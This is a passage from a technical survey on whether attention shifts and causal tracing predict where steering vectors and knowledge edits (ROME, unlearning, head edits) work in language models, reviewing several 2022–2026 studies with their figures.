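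In Ouro, the attention weights of 16 heads recovered nearly everything, while four controls scored zero: the steered value vectors alone, attention weights from an unrelated puzzle, attention weights from the wrong pass through the layers, and steered weights at 16 other heads in the same layers. Das's random sets varied so much that one set of comparison heads would normally be too few, but chance in selecting the heads is unlikely to explain a gap of 97 percentage points.

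Wu and colleagues also swapped attention weights between two steered runs of the graph models, one steered to move one link and the other to move two. With the two-link run's weights, the one-link run gave the two-link answer in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%. The opposite swap raised one-link answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Whether these models move one link or two therefore depends largely on attention.

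This is strong evidence that steering can work by shifting attention, but the tasks favoured that result because following a link or a letter mostly requires looking up the right entry in the prompt. Steering a model to sound afraid of marriage might depend much more on what the attention heads copy. The researchers also picked two of the three graph models because their intermediate answers sometimes advanced by one link and sometimes by two.

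The experiment also doesn't show that someone could have found the 16 heads in Ouro by looking for large shifts in attention. The researchers chose those heads by swapping attention weights on a separate set of puzzles and measuring the effect. They steered the model before the second, third and fourth passes through the layers, while the 16 heads act in the fourth pass. Those heads are a good place to change attention weights, but the researchers do not report adding a vector there.

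### Larger shifts in later layers

In *Steering Where to Listen*, Lin and Lee (2026) used an attention shift to find sounds in a recording. They made a steering vector by comparing an audio model's representations under two instructions, "Focus on the meaningful part of the audio" and "Focus on the entire audio". In Qwen2-Audio, steering with this vector increased the share of attention on the audio, mainly in the later layers. Putting the instruction in the prompt hardly changed that share, and steering with a vector made by comparing prompts with and without the sound hardly changed it either.

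They therefore used the later half of the layers to locate sounds in time. Each of 500 recordings contained three clips of about five seconds, such as a dog, a cat and someone speaking French. For each sound, they steered the model with a vector made from a question about where that sound occurs. They chose the clip-length stretch of audio whose share of attention had grown most relative to the unsteered run. The table shows how much of the right clip this stretch covered.

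| Method | First clip | Middle clip | Last clip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stretch | 20.8% | 41.6% | 20.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, attention shift | 36.9% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, attention shift | 74.0% | 48.3% | 83.9% | 68.7% |

The attention shift clearly contains information about where the sound is, although for middle clips in Audio Flamingo 3 it predicted the location only slightly better than chance. It also predicted the location better than the models did when asked for the start time, which gave averages of 31.8% and 46.8%. But these two methods differ both in whether the model is steered and in how the answer is obtained. A fairer comparison would measure attention in an unsteered model whose prompt asks about the same sound.

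Lin and Lee do not report testing the earlier layers alone. They compared the later half of the layers with all the layers together, and using all of them reduced the overlap by about 5%. Their method gives later layers more weight. If they kept that weighting when they included every layer, the earlier half had only about a quarter of the total weight, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well the earlier layers would work alone.

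The larger shift in later layers may also result from how they steered the model. They computed a vector for each layer, and their description implies that they added one at every layer. A head in layer 25 would then respond to the accumulated effect of many added vectors, and a head in layer 2 to the effect of very few, so the shift could grow with depth even if no layer were special. Adding a vector at one layer at a time would help separate these explanations, but they do not report doing so.

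Lin and Lee call the shift "behaviorally meaningful", but they obtained the locations from the attention weights, not from the steered models' outputs, so it is unknown whether the shift would change the models' answers. Das changed a description by redirecting attention, which makes this plausible for audio models. Swapping the steered and unsteered weights would test it directly.

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar gap. It studies models that listen while they speak, which often miss the first word when a user interrupts. The researchers added a vector at layer 23 of one such model, PersonaPlex, at the start of each interruption, and the share of correct answers rose from 28% to 45%. Attention to the beginning of the interruption also increased. The model may have understood more because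 it attended more to those words, or because the vector changed how it represented them.

### Attention drift after knowledge edits

Attention can also shift after researchers change a model's weights. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, studied this mainly with ROME, a method that inserts a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in New York, a model may answer "New York" even when asked about the tower's colour. If the prompt first repeats the new fact, the model may say the Louvre is in New York too.

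The researchers compared the last token's attention weights before and after each edit, using

drift = Σₗ Σₕ Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ / a′ⱼ)

where the first two sums run over layers l and heads h. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, drift had a correlation of 0.62 with the probability of the wrong answer on questions about other properties of the edited subject. On questions about a different subject, such as the Louvre, the correlation was 0.49. The size of the change in the edited subject's representation was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.01.

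Attention drift and errors could be correlated because stronger edits cause more of both. To test whether the drift causes the errors, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. In the best case, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 89.6% on questions about the edited subject and by 54.0% on questions about other subjects. Restoring only the attention score from the last token of the input to the last token of the subject, such as "Tower", helped about as much as restoring all the weights. In this case, the drift shows which token's attention score matters.

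The reported 739.2% rise in the probability of the right answer on questions about the edited subject is hard to interpret. A rise of that size from the edited model's average of 3.3% would give about 28%, but the unedited model's average was only 8.8%. The two averages may come from different prompts, or restoring the attention weights may do something other than return the model to its original state. The fall in wrong answers is easier to interpret.

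The drift passes on errors that start earlier in the model. ROME changed the matrix in layer 5, while the harmful drift was in middle and upper layers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues copied outputs from the edited model into the original, six layers at a time. Copying MLP outputs near the edit lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs from later layers lowered it by up to 3.74. Together, these effects add up to more than the 5.26-point drop from the full edit, as one would expect if they are stages of the same process.

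### Restraining the drift

Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for drift to the calculation that produces the edit. The penalty applies only to heads that attend to the subject more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. The table shows the results for ROME on GPT-J. The first two rows give the share of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one, and the last two give the share in which the true answer has the higher probability.

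| Prompt | Unedited | Edited | Edited with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 20.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| The edited fact, reworded | 17.7% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Another fact about the same subject | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| Another subject, after a statement of the new fact | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% |

The penalty undid about 60% of the damage on questions about other subjects, but only 23% on questions about the edited subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which a limit on attention would not restore.

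The penalty also weakens the edit more than the table shows. On reworded prompts, the average probability of the new answer fell from 76.9% to 53.7%, though the model still preferred the new answer in nearly every case. A weaker edit would by itself do less harm, so the researchers compared the penalty with changes to ROME's other settings, such as its learning rate. At the same edit strength, the penalty left more of the model's other knowledge intact.

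Some edits seem to need a shift in attention. In a test with 100 facts on the older model GPT-2 XL, researchers stopped the editing method ROME from using changes in attention weights to find its edit. About half of the facts were still easy to insert, and edits to them did less damage than before. For the other half, the share of successful edits fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. The same kind of shift can therefore contribute to both the intended change and the errors, so removing all of it isn't always desirable.

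Wang and colleagues used the attention drift to improve the edit, but kept the edit in the same place. Their penalty changes what ROME writes into the feed-forward matrix at layer 5 and leaves the stored weights of the drifting heads unchanged. The drift was a useful sign of a bad edit, even though it occurred far from where they made the edit.

### Capital letters

Changing only the letter case of a prompt can shift a model's attention. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues tested this on prompts from multiple-choice and reading-comprehension tests. Writing the correct answer in capitals and the surrounding text in lower case raised the attention mass on the answer in Qwen2.5-7B by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Writing the answer in alternating case, as in "cOrReCt", raised attention more, by up to 2.77 points, but lowered accuracy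 by up to 2.88 points.

The two experiments changed behaviour in opposite directions. In all seven text-only models that answer without a separate reasoning step, capitals raised average accuracy, by up to 8.95 points, and alternating case lowered it, by up to 13.96 points. In two reasoning models, neither attention nor accuracy changed much.

Dillitzer and colleagues also tried emphasising the surrounding text instead of the answer. Accuracy fell, although attention to the answer in Qwen2.5-7B changed by less than about 0.4 points. This suggests that average attention to the answer does not explain the whole drop. Changing a word's case also changes its tokens, so the model has different information to copy from them. Alternating case may lower accuracy mainly by making words harder to recognise.

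The gain from capitals could also have come from a model treating them as a hint, because the researchers capitalised the correct answer. A user would not know that answer in advance.

Part of the attention shift may come from the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A word in alternating case usually becomes several tokens, and a word with more tokens can receive more attention in total even if no single token receives more. Dillitzer and colleagues argue against this explanation because the effect appears with several tokenisers. But those tokenisers probably all split unusual spellings into more tokens, so finding the effect with each of them doesn't rule the explanation out.

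Differences in how words split into tokens also make it difficult to test whether the shift produces the effect on accuracy, because the positions in the two runs no longer match. Researchers would have to restrict the swap to words that split into the same number of tokens in both versions. A search for heads that respond to a concept likewise needs two prompts with identical formatting. Otherwise, some of the heads it finds may be responding to capital letters.

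### Choosing a site from a shift

A shift in attention is most useful for choosing a token to edit when the aim is to change which tokens attention heads attend to. Restoring attention to the subject's final token repaired many of the errors that followed a knowledge edit. But the introspection study by Zou and colleagues showed that the token that gains attention need not be the one someone altered.

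The evidence for choosing particular heads is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that the largest shift in any one head predicted errors somewhat better than the sum of shifts over all heads (correlations of 0.55 versus 0.43 for other subjects, and 0.53 versus 0.50 for the edited subject). Restraining only the heads that attended too strongly to the subject also worked better than restraining every head. They do not report a comparison with restraining the same number of randomly chosen heads, which would show whether the size of the shift identifies the right heads to restrain.

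The layer where attention shifts limits where a vector can be added to reproduce the shift. If swapping attention weights shows that a head at layer 20 carries the change, the vector has to be added before that head computes its weights. Adding it after layer 20 would be too late to change that head's attention in the same pass, however large the shifts in later layers are. It could be added to the token that attends, changing the head's query, or to the token it attends to, changing the key and usually the value. The shift doesn't show which of these tokens, or which of the layers up to 20, would work best.

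## Whether locating a behaviour predicts where an edit will work

Using attention to choose an edit site makes sense only if knowing where a model produces a behaviour helps predict where an edit will change it. Researchers have tested this assumption with stronger methods than attention maps, including some that intervene on the model instead of only observing it. If even those methods don't predict where edits work, it would take direct evidence to show that attention weights do.

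### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. It is a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
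2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the saved representation at one token and one layer.

The effect of that representation is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one representation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

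Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the representation of the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the last token of the prompt in the final layers also had a large effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

The researchers then restored the contributions of the MLPs and the attention heads separately. At the subject's last token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the prompt's last token. If they are right, an attention map could show which token the answer was copied from, but not which MLPs recalled it.

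### The ROME edit

They tested this idea with ROME, the knowledge-editing method in the experiments on attention drift. ROME changes the second matrix, W, of one MLP in the middle layers. It treats W as a memory that converts a key k, the pattern of activity inside the MLP, into a value Wk. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method works as follows:

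1. It finds the key k\* for the subject by averaging the MLP's inner activity at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end in that name.
2. It searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ that converts k\* into v\*:

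Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the MLP's output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. This change is small when k has little in common with k\*, so the edit should leave most other facts intact.

On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited statement is only weak evidence for the theory behind ROME. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of them wouldn't show that the model had stored the fact there before the edit.

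### Tracing results and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Many of the facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as

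(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). It should be positive if edits work best where the fact is stored. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

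These figures are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and the others. An edit at the subject's token in the last layer should fail for every fact, because no later layer remains in which attention could carry the change to the end of the prompt.

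Hase and colleagues also ran tests that don't have this problem, using four editing methods on five tasks: inserting a false fact, restoring the answer the model gave to the noisy prompt, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and one they call Fact Forcing. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much that tracing could have explained, but adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2%.

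The one partial exception was Fact Forcing, where the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but of the problems tested it most resembles causal tracing, which also starts from a noisy subject and is meant to recover the true answer. Even here, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better.

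The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for measures of how well an edit carries over to reworded prompts without affecting similar subjects. But all the facts came from short English prompts, and neither model had more than 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing revealed the importance of MLPs at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Tracing thus seems to have helped with the choice of token and component, but it did not help to choose a layer for a particular fact.

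### Reading at one layer and overriding at another

An edit can succeed far from where a fact is stored because layers add to a token's representation instead of replacing it. Suppose the MLPs in layers 8 to 13 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 6. If an edit at layer 5 adds 10 to the score for "Paris", then "Paris" will outscore "Seattle" even though all six MLPs still add their usual amounts. An edit at layer 17 can also work if later heads still copy from that token.

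Causal tracing measures where the information is in a normal run. ROME needs only a place where it can add enough new information. It chooses v\* by its effect on the final answer, which comes after all the later layers, so the search for v\* can compensate if those layers weaken or distort the added information.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to store it. They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so one would expect the layer at which information enters to matter more than it does in their results.

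### Simple and optimised edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch found that editing 16 selected attention heads in Alpaca-7B made the model more truthful than editing random heads did, but the advantage mostly disappeared once they optimised the edits.

The original method chooses the heads by the accuracy of a classifier, called a probe, that it trains on each head's output. For each chosen head, it computes a vector θₕ from the difference between the head's average outputs on true and false answers. With r as the representation and Wₕ as the head's output matrix, the edit is

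r → r + α Σₕ Wₕθₕ

where α is a strength that stays the same for every prompt. Both the choice of heads and the vectors therefore come from the same outputs. At a head with a poor probe, the vector may be mostly noise, so the simple edit would do badly there even if a better vector would have worked.

Wang and Veitch replaced this recipe with a search for the best vectors. They trained the edit to make true answers more likely than false ones, in the form

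r → r + (a · o) Σₕ Wₕbₕ

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, a and the bₕ are learned, and bₕ is zero except at the chosen heads. They judged the model's answers by multiplying a score for truthfulness by a score for informativeness, so that a model could not do well by refusing to commit itself.

The optimised edits worked far better than the simple ones and reversed an earlier finding. With the simple recipe, editing every head had worked no better than editing the chosen 16, which seemed to show that editing the other heads didn't help. With optimised edits, training all the heads' output matrices gave nearly the best possible balance of truthfulness and informativeness.

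When heads were tested one at a time, 5 of the 24 were enough on their own, which may explain why random sets did so well. None of the five had an accurate probe. If about one head in five is enough, a random set of 16 will contain at least one such head about 98% of the time (1 − (19/24)¹⁶ ≈ 0.98).

Wang and Veitch's conclusion that a successful edit is little or no evidence of location seems right for sets of 16 heads, but may be slightly too strong for single heads. If an edit at the true location always succeeded and an edit at a random head succeeded 5 times in 24, success would be about five times as likely at the true location. A success would then be some evidence of location, though it would need support from elsewhere. Edits at the other 19 heads did not succeed, so sites are not all equally good.

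The heads with accurate probes still had a small advantage on one measure, the model's ability to pick the true answer from a fixed list. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but they don't consider the evidence rigorous. The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one behaviour, truthfulness. Many parts of a model could plausibly influence such a broad trait, so the result may not apply to something narrower, such as which panel of a comic a model describes.

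### Editing where the model looks up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) replies that the choice of site matters, but that causal tracing picks the wrong sites. The paper divides recall into two stages. First, MLPs in the early layers look up facts about the subject and add them to its representation. Later components then extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to select these later components. If an editor changes only those, the fact remains in the representation, and the model may extract it by another route when the question is worded differently.

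To find the lookup stage for athletes and their sports, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's representations. The probes' accuracy rose rapidly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they edited the MLPs in those layers. For other kinds of fact, they first found the components that directly affect the answer, and then the MLPs that affect it through those components.

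The researchers edited the models by fine-tuning only the chosen components. On prompts in the same format as the training prompts, the methods of choosing sites performed about equally well in the main editing tests. Their results differed when the same questions were multiple-choice. The table shows the results of trying to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching.

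| Components trained | Basketball facts, original format | Basketball facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

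Attribution patching removed the facts completely in the original format, but the model still answered 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so testing only the original format would have made the edit look completely successful.

The advantage of fact lookup over training the whole model is much smaller, at 8.6 points. On the four-option sports questions, both models scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the word "basketball". The gap may reflect how strongly they avoid it rather than how much knowledge they retain.

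The result for random components is also hard to interpret, because that edit failed even in the original format. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but gave the random components the rate they had chosen for causal tracing. Wang and Veitch's results suggest that random sites should be tested with an edit tuned for them. A random selection of MLPs is a better control, and Guo and colleagues report that fact lookup beat it on multiple-choice questions too. Das found that random sets of attention heads can vary a great deal, so several draws would make this comparison more convincing.

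The clearest gains came when the researchers edited the models to give 16 or 64 individual athletes different sports. Only the edits at the lookup stage carried over usefully to multiple-choice questions. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes, to test whether the models would recover the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup stage. But recovery was similar to that of the lookup stage when the edits trained random components, random MLPs, all the MLPs or the whole model. The relearning test is therefore better evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup stage.

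Guo and colleagues also report that probes could still detect the true sport in the early layers after other edits, but much less so after edits at the lookup stage. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because changing a late MLP can't affect representations in earlier layers.

These findings are mostly compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. In both studies, edits at many sites work when the test closely resembles the training prompt. Guo and colleagues add that results can differ greatly between sites on a harder test, and that understanding the steps of a calculation may let researchers predict which sites do better.

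### Which facts an edit damages

ROME edits the subject's last token, as causal tracing suggested. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL give Chinese as Lionel Messi's native language, but the edit also made it give Shanghai Shenhua as his club. The subject comes before the words that state the relation, such as "is a native speaker of", and a token can't attend to later ones. The representation at the subject's last token therefore can't depend on whether the prompt is about Messi's language or his club, so an edit there can easily affect both.

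They therefore moved the edit to the last token of the relation, in a later layer. They chose this token using a second version of causal tracing, which adds noise to the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP output at this token recovered 2.23 points of probability on average across layers, compared with at most 0.06 at any other token. This is weak evidence that the token is special, because it is also the last token of the prompt, like the final newline that Zhang and colleagues steered.

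Editing at the relation creates the opposite problem, since the change can spread to other subjects. Liu and colleagues added a constraint meant to prevent this. The table shows how often GPT-J preferred the desired answer, which is the new one in the first two columns and the original one in the last two.

| Edit | Edited fact | Edited fact, reworded | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other facts |
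|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.3% | 83.7% | 100.0% |
| ROME, at the subject | 99.9% | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| At the relation, no constraint | 100.0% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 90.7% |
| At the relation, with constraint | 100.0% | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |

All three edits change the target fact almost every time, but their side effects differ. Editing at the subject preserves facts about other people but damages other facts about Messi, while editing at the relation does the reverse. The constraint undoes much of the damage to facts about other subjects, but the edit then carries over less well to reworded prompts, and the generated text is less fluent.

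The average of the four scores is slightly higher for ROME than with the constraint in GPT-J (81.7 against 80.7), and slightly lower in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. No single site is best in these results, so anyone editing a model would have to decide which errors matter most. The kind of damage could be predicted mainly from which tokens can attend to which, and not from the size of the tracing effect.

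### Located neurons that rarely change the answer

Hase and colleagues found that edits often succeed where tracing finds little. Edits can also fail where a locating method finds a lot. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues examined the claim that a few neurons (individual units inside an MLP) store each fact. Supporters find these neurons by using gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to the right answer.

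Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in BERT and found equally clear locations. One neuron stood out for "these" and "those", and another for "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely. But suppressing the neurons the method identified changed the model's choice between right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of cases. Other researchers had edited facts this way with success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%.

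The neuron also affected "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that such neurons store patterns of words that occur together rather than knowledge of grammar or facts. However, setting a neuron to zero is a simple edit, and an optimised change to the same neuron might have done more.

ROME changes the answer far more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits don't spread to closely related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made a lawyer the person to see for a toothache, the model's output for "tooth pain" was still a dentist.

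ROME's formula may explain this, because it gives the edit a large effect only when the MLP's key resembles the one for "Canada" or "toothache", and those words don't appear in the new prompts. The same kind of edit at a different layer would probably not help. Niu and colleagues argue that editors will have to consider the model's whole calculation, including attention, and not only the MLPs. They don't test such an edit, but they reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model better may not help to change it.

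### How far the results apply to attention

None of these experiments used attention weights to choose where to edit. Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues compared sites mainly among MLPs, and Wang and Veitch chose heads by what their outputs contained. Guo and colleagues found attention heads after layer 2 that influence how a model represents an athlete's sport, but left them out of the edit because they might also have other functions.

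The results therefore remove one argument for using attention as a guide, that a place where a model handles some information must be a good place to change it. They don't show that attention is a bad guide, because it could still predict edit success for other reasons. The attention-guided steering of Davarmanesh and colleagues is some evidence that it does when the choice is among a few tokens.

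Where an edit is made may matter less when the edit is optimised than when it is fixed. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the choice of heads mattered with fixed vectors and much less with optimised ones. It also mattered a great deal when Das and Gandikota and Bau redirected heads to a speaker or a comic panel, using the same simple change at every head. An attention map may therefore be more useful for planning a simple, fixed edit than an optimised one.

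The regression that Hase and colleagues used could directly test whether attention predicts where an edit will work. For a few hundred concepts, a researcher could add a steering vector at each token and layer, and record how well it works and how much it harms unrelated answers. Attention would be a useful guide if it predicted either result better than the token's position and the layer's depth alone. The researcher would have to repeat the test with optimised vectors, since the site that looks best with a simple vector may lose its advantage with an optimised one.
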